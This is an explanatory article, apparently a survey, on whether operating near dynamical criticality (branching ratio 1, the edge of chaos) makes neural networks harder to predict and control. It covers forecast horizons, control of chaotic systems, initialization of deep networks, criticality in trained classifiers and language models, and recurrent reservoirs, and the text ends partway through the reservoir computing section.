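# Does operating near dynamical criticality make neural networks harder to predict and control?

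## What a critical point is, and what it means to predict or control a network

A neural network is a collection of simple units that pass signals to one another. In a brain the units are nerve cells, and in an artificial network they are small calculations done by a computer. In both, the strength of the connections largely determines what happens to a small disturbance, such as one extra nerve impulse or a slight change in an input. The disturbance fades within a few steps if the connections are weak, but spreads until it has altered most of the network's activity if they are strong. The critical point is the connection strength, or more generally the parameter value, that separates these two regimes. A network is subcritical if disturbances die out, supercritical if they grow, and near-critical if it is close to the critical point on either side.

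According to the critical brain hypothesis, brains operate near such a point and process information best there. Machine learning researchers have made similar claims about artificial networks and the process that trains them. Quanta Magazine's *When Does the Brain Operate at Peak Performance?* explains the reasoning with a guessing game. One player activates some of the 40 neurons in the first layer of a ten-layer network, and the other player, who sees only the last layer, has to guess how many were activated. If the connections are weak, almost no neurons in the last layer fire, and if they are strong, nearly all of them do, regardless of how many the first player activated. The number stays roughly the same only at intermediate strengths, where 12 active neurons in the first layer might lead to anywhere from nine to 15 in the last.

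A network that does not damp the signal also does not damp chance variations along the way, which can produce a spread like the one from nine to 15. Whether this makes a near-critical network harder to predict is a separate question from whether it makes the network harder to control. Both questions require some terms from dynamical systems theory.

### States, disturbances and the Lyapunov exponent

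A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule that turns the present state into the next one. The state is a list of numbers containing everything the rule needs, such as the current activity of every unit in a network. A trajectory is the sequence of states that follows from a given starting state, and a perturbation is a small change to the state.

We can see what a perturbation does by running the system from two almost identical states and tracking the gap between the trajectories. As long as the gap stays small, each step multiplies it by a matrix called the Jacobian. The entry in row i and column j measures how much the next value of unit i changes when the present value of unit j changes slightly. Over many steps, the Jacobians multiply together, and Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues give the standard result in *Predictability*: for almost every starting state, the gap eventually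 grows or shrinks like e^(λt), where t is the number of steps and λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent.

In the simplest case, the state is a single number x, and each step multiplies it by a constant a. The Jacobian is then a, and the exponent is the natural logarithm of a.

- With a = 0.9 the exponent is about −0.105, and ten steps shrink a gap to 35% of its size.
- With a = 1.1 the exponent is about +0.095, and ten steps enlarge the gap 2.6 times.
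- With a = 1 the exponent is zero and the gap stays as it was.

A system whose largest exponent is negative is ordered: nearby trajectories converge, and the difference between their starting points disappears. A system is chaotic when its largest exponent is positive, so that nearby trajectories separate exponentially, and its state stays within bounds. The second condition is needed because the rule that multiplies x by 1.1 also has a positive exponent, but it just sends x off to infinity. A network meets this condition when the activity of its units is limited. The boundary between order and chaos, where the largest exponent is zero, is called the edge of chaos.

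### The branching process

Lyapunov exponents describe how a tiny gap between two states grows or shrinks under a fixed rule. The branching process is instead a random model, and it allows exact calculations near its critical point. Each active unit activates a random number of other units at the next step and then falls silent. The average of that number is the branching ratio, m. Here we assume the number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice when many possible events each have a small chance of happening. An avalanche is the burst of activity that starts with one active unit and ends when no units are active.

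The expected number of active units after n steps is m^n, so the critical value of m is 1. Activity is certain to die out when m is at or below 1 (*Stochastic individual-bases models*, 2026). Above 1, it has some chance of continuing forever, but at m = 1.1 about 82% of avalanches still die out.

How large is the whole avalanche? Call the total number of activations T, counting the first. T equals 1 plus the totals of all the avalanches that the first unit's direct successors start, and each of those has the same distribution as T itself. There are m successors on average, so the mean of T equals 1 + m × (mean of T), which gives

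mean of T = 1/(1 − m).

The variance V has two sources. The successors' avalanches vary in size, which contributes mV. The number of successors also varies, and for a Poisson distribution this contributes m times the squared mean. So V = mV + m/(1 − m)², and therefore

V = m/(1 − m)³.

After n steps, activity has fallen to a fraction m^n of its starting value. It reaches about 37% of that value after −1/ln m steps, which is called the relaxation time.

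| Branching ratio m | Mean total response | Standard deviation | Standard deviation ÷ mean | Relaxation time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 3 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 995 | 9.95 | 99.5 |

Between m = 0.9 and m = 0.99, the network's average response and memory both grow about tenfold, while the standard deviation of avalanche size grows 33-fold. The typical avalanche hardly changes. The median size is 2 in both cases, because around four in ten first activations trigger nothing. The growth comes from rare, very large avalanches, which account for most of the mean size of 100 at m = 0.99. *Field-theoretic approach to the universality of branching processes* (2018) derives that avalanche sizes at the critical point follow a pure power law, a distribution with no characteristic size. Every avalanche still ends, but the mean size is infinite.

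The factor 1/(1 − m) is also the network's susceptibility, meaning how strongly it responds to a small, lasting input. If h new activations arrive from outside at every step, average activity settles at h/(1 − m). Wilting and Priesemann (2019), in *Between Perfectly Critical and Fully Irregular*, fitted this model to recordings from animal brains. They conclude, in agreement with the table, that a network closer to the critical point amplifies small stimuli better and varies more from trial to trial. Both effects occur because, when m is close to 1, each activation triggers almost one more on average, whether it began with a signal or by chance. Wilting, Dehning and colleagues (2018), in *Operating in a Reverberating Regime Enables Rapid Tuning of Network States*, add that in a branching process all these properties depend on m alone, so they can only change together. They leave open whether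 a better-designed network could adjust them separately.

Averages are also harder to predict near criticality. Estimating the mean avalanche size to within 10% (one standard error) takes 900 avalanches at m = 0.9 and 9,900 at m = 0.99. Small errors in m also matter more. Wilting and colleagues calculate that raising m from 0.94 to 0.99 makes the network six times as sensitive, whereas raising it by the same amount from 0.5 increases sensitivity by about 11%. If an estimate of m could be off by 0.005 either way, the predicted mean response lies between 9.5 and 10.5 at m = 0.9, and between 67 and 200 at m = 0.99.

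In partial compensation, researchers can estimate the branching ratio well near criticality, given a long enough record, because changes in the ratio strongly affect what they observe. *Fisher Information Metric as a model-free measure of proximity to criticality* (2026) computes how strongly the distribution of observations from a branching process shifts when the ratio changes, and finds a sharp peak at a ratio of 1.

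### The forecast horizon in a chaotic system

Chaos limits forecasts differently. The rule may involve no chance at all, and the forecast fails anyway, because nobody measures the starting state exactly. The initial error grows like e^(λt), and the forecast is of use until the error reaches whatever size the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for the time gives the forecast horizon in Boffetta and colleagues:

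horizon ≈ ln(tolerance ÷ initial error) ÷ λ.

With an exponent of 0.1 per step and an initial error one thousandth of the tolerance, the horizon is 69 steps. An instrument a thousand times more precise extends it to 138 steps, and each further thousandfold improvement adds another 69. Reducing the exponent helps far more than improving the instrument, since at 0.01 per step the same thousandfold improvement adds 691 steps. A network just inside the chaotic regime can therefore be forecast step by step over a longer horizon than one deep inside it.

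The formula assumes that small errors all grow at the same rate, but they may not in a system with many interacting scales. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, describe the butterfly effect in its strict sense: in physics-based weather models, the tiniest initial differences grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so better measurement extends the forecast by even less than the formula's logarithmic gain. They also trained neural networks on a simplified weather-like system with slow, large-scale variables and fast, small-scale ones. A network trained only on the large scales, at coarse time intervals, had a Lyapunov exponent about one-eighth of the true system's, and it forecast the large scales better than a network trained on everything. A system's prediction horizon therefore depends on which quantities people want to forecast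 and in how much detail.

Criticality is therefore different from chaos. Chaos occurs across a whole range of parameter values, those with a positive Lyapunov exponent, while the edge of chaos is the border of that range, where small errors no longer grow exponentially. In the branching process, a forecaster who knows the starting state perfectly (one active unit) still cannot say whether two activations will follow or two thousand, because chance enters at every step. Measuring the starting state more precisely would therefore not help, whereas in a chaotic system without noise it always extends the forecast, though only in proportion to the logarithm of the added precision. A system can also be strongly chaotic while its long-run averages stay steady and respond only mildly to a lasting push.

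### Two kinds of prediction, and control

"Unpredictable" is too blunt a word because a system's averages can stay steady even when its exact behavior can't be forecast. Trajectory prediction means forecasting the exact state or output a system will produce, such as whether it will rain in Lisbon next Tuesday. Statistical prediction means forecasting averages, rates or distributions over many runs, such as how many rainy days Lisbon has in a normal November. Old records are enough to make statistical predictions, even for dates too far ahead for trajectory prediction to work.

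Meteorologists conventionally put the limit of trajectory prediction for the weather at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports skilful forecasts to at least 33 days, but these are hindcasts, in which an algorithm adjusted the starting conditions until a machine-learning model reproduced weather that had already happened. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that such models generally lack the rapid growth of small errors, so the result is better evidence that good starting conditions exist for the model than that anyone could measure them beforehand.

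Climate projection is a harder kind of statistical prediction. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, stress that it is more than weather forecasting with a longer lead time. It aims to estimate how the statistics of the Earth system change under altered conditions, such as higher greenhouse gas concentrations. Many of those conditions have never occurred in the observed record, so past data are not enough. The forecaster needs to know the susceptibility, which is how strongly averages respond to a lasting change. Near a critical point, the susceptibility is large and depends steeply on the exact parameter value. Criticality hampers statistical prediction less when conditions stay the same, because the forecaster then mainly needs more data.

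Feedback control means measuring a system repeatedly and correcting it according to the measurements. It can work without long-range prediction, as when a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast. The controller's forecast only has to reach the next measurement. With an exponent of 0.1 per step and a measurement every ten steps, an error grows only 2.7-fold before the controller can correct it again, however long the system runs. Prediction alone doesn't make control possible, since astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead but can't change them. A controller must also be able to push the state in the directions in which errors grow, and to push hard enough.

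Some chaotic systems can be controlled. Dubé and Després set out methods for doing so in *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, where they also quote the older opinion that chaotic motion is neither predictable nor controllable. In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) worked with a three-variable model of chaotic weather whose trajectory moves unpredictably between two wings, and kept it on one of them. They ran many forecasts from slightly different starting states and used the difference between the best and the worst to design a small nudge. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) achieved the same control with smaller nudges, which could be smaller still when the controller planned further ahead. Chaos amplifies a well-aimed correction just as it amplifies an error, by a factor of about a thousand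 in 69 steps when the exponent is 0.1.

It is less clear how far this applies to large, realistic systems. The early work used toy models, and *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) presents the first application of the method to a tropical cyclone, also in simulation.

### Three boundaries with one name

Tian, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical foundations of studying criticality in the brain*, complain that neuroscientists study too many distinct phenomena under the name of criticality without classifying them. With artificial networks included, at least three boundaries need separate treatment:

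- Avalanche criticality is the point where the branching ratio equals 1.
- The edge of chaos is the point where the largest Lyapunov exponent equals zero.
- The edge of stability concerns training. It is the regime in which the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, hovers near 2 divided by the learning rate.

Criticality also has other senses. For example, *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* (2010) distinguishes dynamical criticality from statistical criticality, which concerns how probability is spread over a system's possible states.

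The word "order" is also used for opposite sides of the critical point. In their glossary, Tian and colleagues call subcritical activity disordered and supercritical activity ordered, because weakly connected neurons fire at random and strongly connected ones fire together. In the study of chaos, "order" refers to the side where disturbances die out. Asking what happens to a disturbance in each case is safer than relying on the word.

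Kanders and Stoop (2016), in *Is cortical criticality unique?*, tested whether avalanche criticality and the edge of chaos are the same thing. They simulated a network of 128 spiking neurons, each connected to five others, and increased a single factor that scaled all the connection strengths. Avalanches were small at the lowest setting, followed a power law at the middle one, and included an excess of very large ones at the highest. Because power laws can also arise without criticality, they ran further checks on the middle network. For example, long avalanches of different durations had roughly the same shape once rescaled, and the exponents for size and duration were related as theory requires at a critical point.

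They then calculated the Lyapunov exponents. If the two boundaries coincided, the largest exponent should have passed from negative through zero to positive as the connections grew stronger. It was positive throughout, at 17.8 per second in the subcritical and critical networks and 16.4 in the supercritical one. By the horizon formula, measuring the avalanche-critical network a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction horizon by about 0.4 seconds.

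The chaos came from one neuron that fired spontaneously, drove the others, and was chaotic even in isolation. The experiment therefore shows that the two boundaries can lie apart, not that they usually do. A later study of the same kind of network, *Robust transformations of firing patterns for neural networks*, varied the connection strength over its whole biologically meaningful range and found one avalanche critical point, again without an edge of chaos beside it. According to Kanders and Stoop, the few earlier studies that found both transitions together had used simplified units with no dynamics of their own. *Edge of chaos and scale-free avalanches in neural networks* (Kuśmierz, Ogawa and Toyoizumi, 2019) also treats the two together, in a model where a few connections are far stronger than the rest. Whether the boundaries meet depends on the network, and power-law avalanches alone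 are weak evidence of how fast its trajectories diverge.

### What a network iterates over

Describing a network's dynamics also requires specifying what counts as a time step. The obvious example is the time steps of a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, but there are others. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes a language model as three iterated maps, which run over its layers, its training steps and the tokens (words or pieces of words) it generates. The state and the disturbance differ between the three maps.

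| Iteration over | State | Example of a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Activity at one layer | A slightly altered input |
| Recurrent time steps | Activity of all units at one moment | One extra spike |
| Training steps | The network's weights | A slightly different initial weight |
| Generated tokens | The text so far | One changed word |

Farid points out that the analogy with a pendulum or the weather is looser for some of these than for others. A signal passes through between six and about 100 layers and then stops, so a Lyapunov exponent, which describes long-run behavior, has to be replaced by a finite-time measure. In training, the data and often the learning rate change, so the update rule changes from step to step. In text generation, the state gets longer with every token, so it never returns to an earlier one, although the model's recent output may repeat.

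A network can be close to a critical boundary in one process, such as training, and far from one in another, such as the passage of signals through its layers. Halving the learning rate partway through training immediately doubles the threshold for the edge of stability, but it doesn't change the current weights or the signals passing through the layers. Similarly, raising a trained language model's sampling temperature makes it choose less likely tokens more often, which changes the course of its text without changing any weights.

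## How signals grow or fade across the layers of a deep network

A deep network's weights start as random numbers. Engineers choose how large these numbers are on average, which largely determines whether a difference between two inputs is still present at the last layer. If the weights are too small, photographs of a cat and a truck produce nearly the same activity after a few dozen layers. If they are too large, two almost identical photographs of the cat produce quite different activity. Training is difficult in both cases because the last layer no longer reflects how the inputs are related.

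In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), Poole, Lahiri and colleagues located the boundary between these two cases with mean-field theory, a method from physics for describing a very large system by the average behavior of its parts.

### What one layer does to a small difference

Each unit in these networks takes a weighted sum of the outputs of all N units in the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through an activation function. The example here uses tanh, which is steep near zero and flattens toward −1 and 1. The weights come from a bell curve with mean zero and variance w/N, and the biases from one with variance b.

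Suppose two inputs differ slightly, so that the sums in some layer differ by small amounts u. At each unit, tanh turns u into u times its slope at that point. Each unit in the next layer then adds up N of these differences, each multiplied by a random weight. The weights are independent and average zero, so the cross terms cancel on average, and the mean squared difference comes out multiplied by

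χ = w × (mean squared slope of tanh).

The slope depends on how large the sums are, since large sums push units onto the flat parts of tanh. Call the mean squared sum q. It settles where

q = w × (mean of tanh² over the units) + b,

and Poole and colleagues found that it often gets there within four layers, regardless of the size of the input.

A small difference between two signals shrinks from layer to layer when χ is below 1 (the ordered side) and grows when χ is above 1 (the chaotic side). The edge of chaos is at χ = 1. Each layer multiplies the squared difference by χ, so the distance between the signals changes by a factor of √χ per layer, and the Lyapunov exponent per layer is half the logarithm of χ.

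For a bias variance of 0.05, *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (Bukva, de Gier and colleagues, 2023) gives a critical weight variance of 1.76, with q settling at about 0.57. The mean squared slope of tanh is then 0.568, and 1.76 × 0.568 = 1.00. The same two formulas give the other rows of the table.

| Weight variance w | q | Mean squared slope | χ | Small gap after 100 layers |
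|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.626 | 0.94 | 4% of its original size |
| 1.7 | 0.53 | 0.580 | 0.987 | 51% |
| 1.76 | 0.57 | 0.568 | 1.00 | roughly unchanged |
| 2.5 | 1.06 | 0.454 | 1.13 | about 500 times larger |

Raising w by 42%, from 1.76 to 2.5, raises χ by only 13%, because more units sit on the flat parts of tanh. The chaos is also mild if the network is shallow. At w = 2.5, the Lyapunov exponent is about 0.06 per layer, so 20 layers enlarge a small gap by a factor of only 3.5. Poole and colleagues call this short-lived growth transient chaos.

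Chaotic networks do have an advantage, which is that deep ones can compute very complex functions. When Poole and colleagues fed a circle of inputs through an ordered network, the circle contracted toward a point, while a chaotic network folded it into a tangle whose curvature grew exponentially with depth. They proved that no shallow network can efficiently compute such functions.

Anyone who has the weights can compute a network's exact output by running it, and this is equally easy in the ordered and chaotic regimes. The regimes differ in how well that output can be used to predict the output for a slightly altered input. Statistical prediction also works in the chaotic regime. Poole and colleagues used only w and b to predict how the correlation between two inputs changes from layer to layer, and simulations of networks with 1,000 units per layer matched their predictions in both regimes.

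### How close to the edge a deep network has to start

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned χ into a limit on depth. On the ordered side, the mean squared gap between two inputs falls to 37% of its value over

depth scale = −1/ln χ layers.

This is the formula for the relaxation time of a branching process, with χ in place of the branching ratio, and it too goes to infinity at 1. The depth scale is 16 layers at w = 1.5 and about 75 at w = 1.7. (On the chaotic side, the correlation between two inputs settles at a value below 1, and its depth scale follows a different formula that also diverges at the edge.)

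Signals also travel backward during training. Backpropagation, the standard training method, starts from the error at the output and works back layer by layer to compute the gradient, which describes how each weight contributed to the error. Each layer on the way back multiplies the gradient's mean square by the same χ, so early layers receive almost no gradient in an ordered network and an enormous one in a chaotic network. Measurements in random networks with 240 layers agreed well with this prediction, with deviations near the critical point. Schoenholz and colleagues attribute these deviations mainly to the limited number of units per layer, since the theory assumes infinitely many.

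They then trained networks with 10 to 300 layers and weight variances between 1 and 4 to recognize handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). Training worked up to a depth of about six depth scales, whichever dataset or training algorithm they used. At that depth the squared gap has shrunk about 400-fold, but they don't explain why the limit is six. In the example, the limit is about 95 layers at w = 1.5 and 450 at w = 1.7. On the ordered side, χ must be at least 0.94 to train a 100-layer network and at least 0.98 to train a 300-layer one. Deep networks of this plain kind therefore have to start near criticality, while shallow ones can start much further from it.

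Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units each time an input passes through the network, removes the critical point. Two copies of the same input then produce different activity, so no weight variance can preserve the similarity between inputs across indefinitely many layers. Switching off 1% of the units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

### Why the edge of chaos does not guarantee good training

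Each bias variance b has its own critical weight variance w, so the edge of chaos is a line. Bukva and colleagues trained 100-layer networks at many places along it. At ordinary learning rates, nearly all the networks with w up to about 2.5 learned MNIST equally well, but beyond that accuracy fell sharply. With lower learning rates the drop came at a higher w, and on CIFAR-10 it was gradual. They attribute the drop to saturation. As w and b rise together along the line, more units sit on the flat parts of tanh, where gradients vanish. They calculated that the outputs of tanh are spread most evenly between −1 and 1 at w = 2.00 and b = 0.104, and saturation begins to hurt accuracy somewhere beyond that point.

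Bukva and colleagues found that their 300-layer networks learned poorly whenever they started away from the edge of chaos. They conclude that starting at the edge is necessary for the best training but not sufficient. They measured accuracy after a fixed number of passes through the data, and say the differences between starting points along the edge might disappear with unlimited training.

Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, go further and argue that most of the edge of chaos is the wrong place to look for criticality. Along this line, the network preserves the relation between two inputs, but the strength of each individual signal still settles to a standard value within a few layers. They therefore looked for the settings where signal strength in the deep layers changes most steeply with w. They call this response a susceptibility,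 although it is a response to a change in connection strength rather than to a lasting outside input. With zero bias, the susceptibility becomes infinite at w = 1. As the bias grows, the peak becomes finite, flattens and finally vanishes. The line of peaks meets the edge of chaos only at w = 1 and b = 0.

To test which line matters, they trained networks with 400 layers of 300 units on MNIST for ten passes through the data. Accuracy was highest where the susceptibility was high. The trainable region narrowed as the bias variance grew, and at b ≈ 0.006 the networks no longer learned.

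That seems to conflict with the work of Schoenholz and colleagues, who trained deep networks at b = 0.05, but depth probably explains the difference. Bukva and colleagues found that networks on the edge of chaos at b = 0.05 trained efficiently up to about 270 layers and then declined, so a 400-layer network trained for only ten passes should fail there. The two lines imply similar settings for very small biases, and the choice between them matters mostly for plain networks far deeper than those needed in practice.

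Ghavasieh and colleagues also measured avalanches in untrained networks. An avalanche here begins when an input enters the network and continues through the layers for as long as the signal stays stronger than it was at the start. In networks with 3,000 layers and between 25 and 1,000 units per layer, they recorded about four million avalanches. Avalanche sizes and durations followed power laws with exponents of 1.34 and 1.53, respectively, close to the values for the crackling of a magnet as its magnetization changes. In theory, these two exponents determine a third, which describes how average size grows with duration. For the widest network, the predicted value of this third exponent was 1.59 and the measured value was 1.53.

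The researchers picked the weight variance for each width by looking for the straightest power law, so the relation between the exponents is better evidence than the power laws themselves. They found weaker power laws in three ResNets, a widely used type of image classifier, but these were also untrained. *Criticality & Deep Learning I* (2017) had searched trained networks for power laws and found them only in autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input.

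### How residual connections and normalization soften the transition

Modern networks can have hundreds of layers without such careful tuning, partly because of residual connections. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to compute a correction to that input.

A rough calculation shows why this helps. Suppose the correction alone would multiply the mean squared difference between two inputs by 0.01, and the difference it produces is unrelated to the one already present. The two contributions add, so each layer multiplies the squared difference by 1.01, and 100 layers multiply it by 2.7. Doubling the correction's contribution to 0.02 raises that total to 7.2. In a plain network, doubling χ from 1 to 2 multiplies the squared difference over 100 layers by about 10^30, as long as the difference stays small. The residual network has no sharp boundary in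 the usual sense, because the copied signal keeps differences from dying out and they grow slowly while the corrections are small. Farid describes such a network as taking small time steps through a continuous process, and points out that several methods for stabilizing transformers, the type of network behind language models, amount to choosing the step size.

Normalization is the other common remedy. It rescales a layer's activity to a standard size, which also rescales any difference between two inputs. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, studied its effect on self-attention, which transformers use to mix information between tokens. Self-attention's sensitivity needs to be limited because it has no upper bound if the inputs can be arbitrarily large (*Chaos in reason*, 2026).

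Tomihari and Karakida proved that, with normalization, the most that one update can stretch a small change is

(g/R) × (1 + η × A),

where A is the most that attention alone can stretch it, η is the step size, g is the largest of the scaling factors that the normalization layer learns, and R is the length of the shortest token vector before rescaling. If vectors double in length and nothing else changes, the limit halves. Activity that threatens to explode is therefore divided by its own size at every step.

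They also computed Lyapunov exponents for looped models, which apply the same attention layer repeatedly. Normalization lowered the largest exponent, and in the models that performed best, the largest exponent was close to zero. This is an association within one family of models, and ordinary transformers, unlike these, have different weights in every layer. But it suggests that normalization, a common component, keeps networks near criticality without anyone tuning the weights for it.

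### Where trained networks end up

Mean-field theory describes networks with random weights, but trained weights are not random. In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) tracked the exponents during training. For a given input, the finite-time exponent is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the network stretches any small change to that input, divided by the number of layers. They initialized networks with eight layers of 50 units on the ordered side, at the edge of chaos and on the chaotic side. In all three cases, training shifted the distribution of exponents across inputs until it was centered around zero.

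Vock and Meisel (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, using 80 published image classifiers from 21 groups of architectures, all trained on the same 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. They measured how far each classifier was from criticality using its largest finite-time exponent and a stand-in for the branching ratio, which was the average activity of the output layer divided by that of the input layer.

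Over the decade, the networks became more accurate, and both measures came more than ten times closer to their critical values. In a statistical model of accuracy, the two criticality measures explained 32–50% of the variation, while the numbers of parameters and modules explained 7–20%. All four measures together explained just over 60%. When researchers retrained existing architectures with an improved recipe, accuracy rose by a median of 2.8 percentage points, and most of the networks again moved closer to criticality.

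None of this shows that criticality caused the improvement, since newer networks differ from older ones in many other ways. Another problem is that the exponent is an average per layer, so it gets smaller as networks get deeper, even if their total sensitivity stays the same. Vock and Meisel checked for this by using the total stretching without dividing by depth, and it still correlated with accuracy.

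Vock and Meisel's training experiments are better evidence of a causal effect. They added a penalty that grows with the squared distance between a network's exponent and a chosen target. A small network learned MNIST best when its exponent was near zero. They then trained networks on 2,000 tasks in a row, each requiring the network to distinguish two kinds of photograph. With standard training, accuracy declined over the sequence and the exponent drifted upward. The penalty prevented this decline as effectively as an established remedy that resets little-used units, but too strong a penalty slightly reduced accuracy because it began to overwrite what the network had learned. They also tried targets of −0.2 and 0.2, and in the MNIST experiment accuracy peaked at zero rather than below it. This is some evidence against the possibility that the penalty helps only by making oversensitive networks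 less sensitive, for reasons unrelated to criticality.

All 80 published networks were supercritical, so moving closer to criticality made them less sensitive to small changes in the input. The more accurate classifiers tended to be less sensitive, whereas we would expect them to be more sensitive if good performance made networks less predictable. The penalty also shows that engineers can measure a network's distance from criticality and adjust it during training.

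Farid's measurements on two small language models suggest a different conclusion. The models are from the Pythia family, whose developers published copies saved at various stages of training. For eight prompts of 16 tokens each, Farid estimated how strongly each layer stretches a small change in the direction to which the layer is most sensitive, beyond the general growth of activity.

| | Pythia-70M (6 layers) | Pythia-160M (12 layers) |
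|---|---|---|
| Average exponent of single layers, before training | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| The same, after training | 2.32 | 2.17 |
| Exponent per layer of the whole stack, before training | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| The same, after training | about 1.1 | 0.58 |

An exponent of 0.75 corresponds to a twofold stretch and one of 2.32 to a tenfold stretch, so single layers became far more sensitive. The network as a whole changed much less, because the direction that one layer stretches most is increasingly not the direction that the next layer stretches most. (The figures for the whole stack include the general growth of activity, so they are not directly comparable with those for single layers.)

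Even so, the exponent for the whole stack did not move toward zero. With an exponent of 0.58 over 12 layers, a small change in the worst direction grows about a thousandfold, compared with roughly 220-fold before training. The tests covered only two small models and a handful of short prompts, but they show that training does not always bring a network closer to the edge of chaos.

### Are near-critical networks fragile?

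An adversarial input is one that someone has altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. χ is a poor guide to how vulnerable a network is to such inputs, because it averages over all directions in which an input could change, while an attacker looks for the worst one. Even a single wide layer of random weights without an activation function, set so that χ = 1, doubles a change in its most sensitive direction while preserving the average squared size of changes. *Optimal Machine Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2019), which studies image-recognition networks, also defines the edge by a Jacobian norm that averages over directions.

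Any classifier also has to be sensitive somewhere, since its output must change when the input crosses from one class to another. To map where this happens, Storm and colleagues first trained networks to classify points in a plane as inside or outside a circle. In narrow networks, the large positive exponents formed a ridge along the boundary between the two classes. The ridge became sharper with more layers, but the total stretching on it leveled off, because the network only has to turn the distance between neighboring points on opposite sides into a clear difference in output. If those points are 0.01 apart and the outputs have to differ by 1, the network must stretch the gap 100-fold. The exponent is then 0.46 per layer with ten layers and 0.23 with 20, although both networks are equally sensitive. A deep network can therefore be sensitive even if its exponent is near zero.

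They found a similar pattern in a network with 16 layers of 20 units that classified 98.88% of handwritten digits correctly. For typical examples of a digit, the exponents were very small or negative, so small changes to the input hardly affected the output. Exponents were much larger in the regions between digits. On test images with large exponents, the network made more errors, and ten networks trained from different starting weights gave more uncertain predictions as a group. A large exponent could therefore be used to flag an unreliable answer.

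The exponent is less useful as a warning of an attack. Storm and colleagues followed one adversarial path, along which small changes to an image of a 9 led the network to classify it as a 4. The exponent was small at first, rose as the path approached the boundary between the two classes, and fell again on the other side. Both the original and the altered image can therefore lie in regions where the exponent is small. An input's protection depends on its distance from the nearest boundary, which the exponent at that input does not measure.

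The evidence suggests that narrow networks are sensitive mainly near decision boundaries, rather than fragile in general. This may not hold for wide networks. The ridges of high sensitivity faded as Storm and colleagues added units to each layer, because a very wide network can separate the classes by spreading the inputs out in a high-dimensional space. They suggest that this could change how vulnerable a network is to adversarial attacks, but they did not test it.

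A direct test would train otherwise identical networks to different exponents, match them for accuracy, and compare the smallest change that makes each one fail. Vock and Meisel's penalty would suit this test. They report that it makes networks more robust, by which they mean that the results depend less on the random starting weights, not that the networks withstand altered images.

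## Memory, computation and chaos in recurrent networks

A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself, so each new input combines with the effects of earlier ones. This gives the network a memory, but it also makes its state depend on a long history of inputs and noise. Researchers can vary the strength of the network's connections and measure how its memory, accuracy and sensitivity to disturbances change together.

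### The transition to chaos at gain 1

Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers introduced the standard model in 1988. It has N units, and a random weight connects each unit to every other. Clark (2026), in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, writes it in discrete time steps:

x_i(n+1) = (1 − δ) x_i(n) + δ Σ_j J_ij tanh(x_j(n)).

Here x_i(n) is the activity of unit i at step n, J_ij is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i, and δ is the fraction of the old activity that each step replaces. The weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance g²/N, where g is the coupling gain. The model has no outside input and no noise.

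When δ = 1, each time step does the same calculation as one layer of the deep networks described earlier, with weight variance g² and no bias, except that every step uses the same weights. If all units are silent, they stay silent. Near silence, tanh has a slope of about 1, and in a large network a small disturbance changes by a factor of about g per step in the long run. It dies out if g is below 1. If g is above 1, it grows until tanh limits it, and the activity then keeps fluctuating chaotically.

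The largest Lyapunov exponent in the chaotic regime is ln(g × √(mean squared slope of tanh)), which is half the logarithm of χ from the deep-network calculation. The table below lists its value for a few gains, with the result of the horizon formula in the last column.

| Gain g | Lyapunov exponent per step | Extra forecast from measuring the state 1,000 times more precisely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.105 | Not needed, since errors die out |
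| 1.1 | 0.005 | About 1,350 steps |
| 1.5 | 0.065 | About 106 steps |
| 2 | 0.156 | About 44 steps |

Chaos sets in gently, as it does in deep networks. At g = 1.1 the network is chaotic but still quite predictable.

Pazó (2024), in *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network*, found that chaos appears abruptly if the activation function's slope has a local minimum at zero. The exponent is then well above zero as soon as chaos begins, so a network just past the transition doesn't have the long forecast horizon of the tanh network. Large networks with a sufficiently sharp activation function are chaotic at every gain, according to *Transition to chaos in random neuronal networks* (2015).

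The largest exponent also doesn't measure how many directions errors grow in. A network of N units has N exponents, and the 1988 paper left their full distribution as an open problem. Clark derived it for large networks, starting from a first solution by the AI model GPT-6 Astra, and the results closely matched simulations with 4,096 units. The number of directions in which errors grow is proportional to N, so a controller has more of them to correct in a larger network. But in the continuous-time version of the model, the chaotic activity occupies a region whose dimension stays below about a tenth of N, so errors in a network of 1,000 units would grow in fewer than about 100 independent directions.

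### Reservoir computing and the length of memory

Most tests of computation near the boundary use reservoir computing. Experimenters train only a readout, which is a weighted sum of the activities of units in a random recurrent network, the reservoir. They can therefore vary the reservoir's dynamics without training it for a particular task.

The two original versions of reservoir computing, the echo state network and the liquid state machine, need fading memory, meaning that the present state depends only on recent inputs. Legenstein and Maass (2005) explain in *What makes a dynamical system computationally powerful?* that this essentially amounts to being on the ordered side of the transition. There, two copies of the network that start in different states but receive the same inputs end up in the same state.

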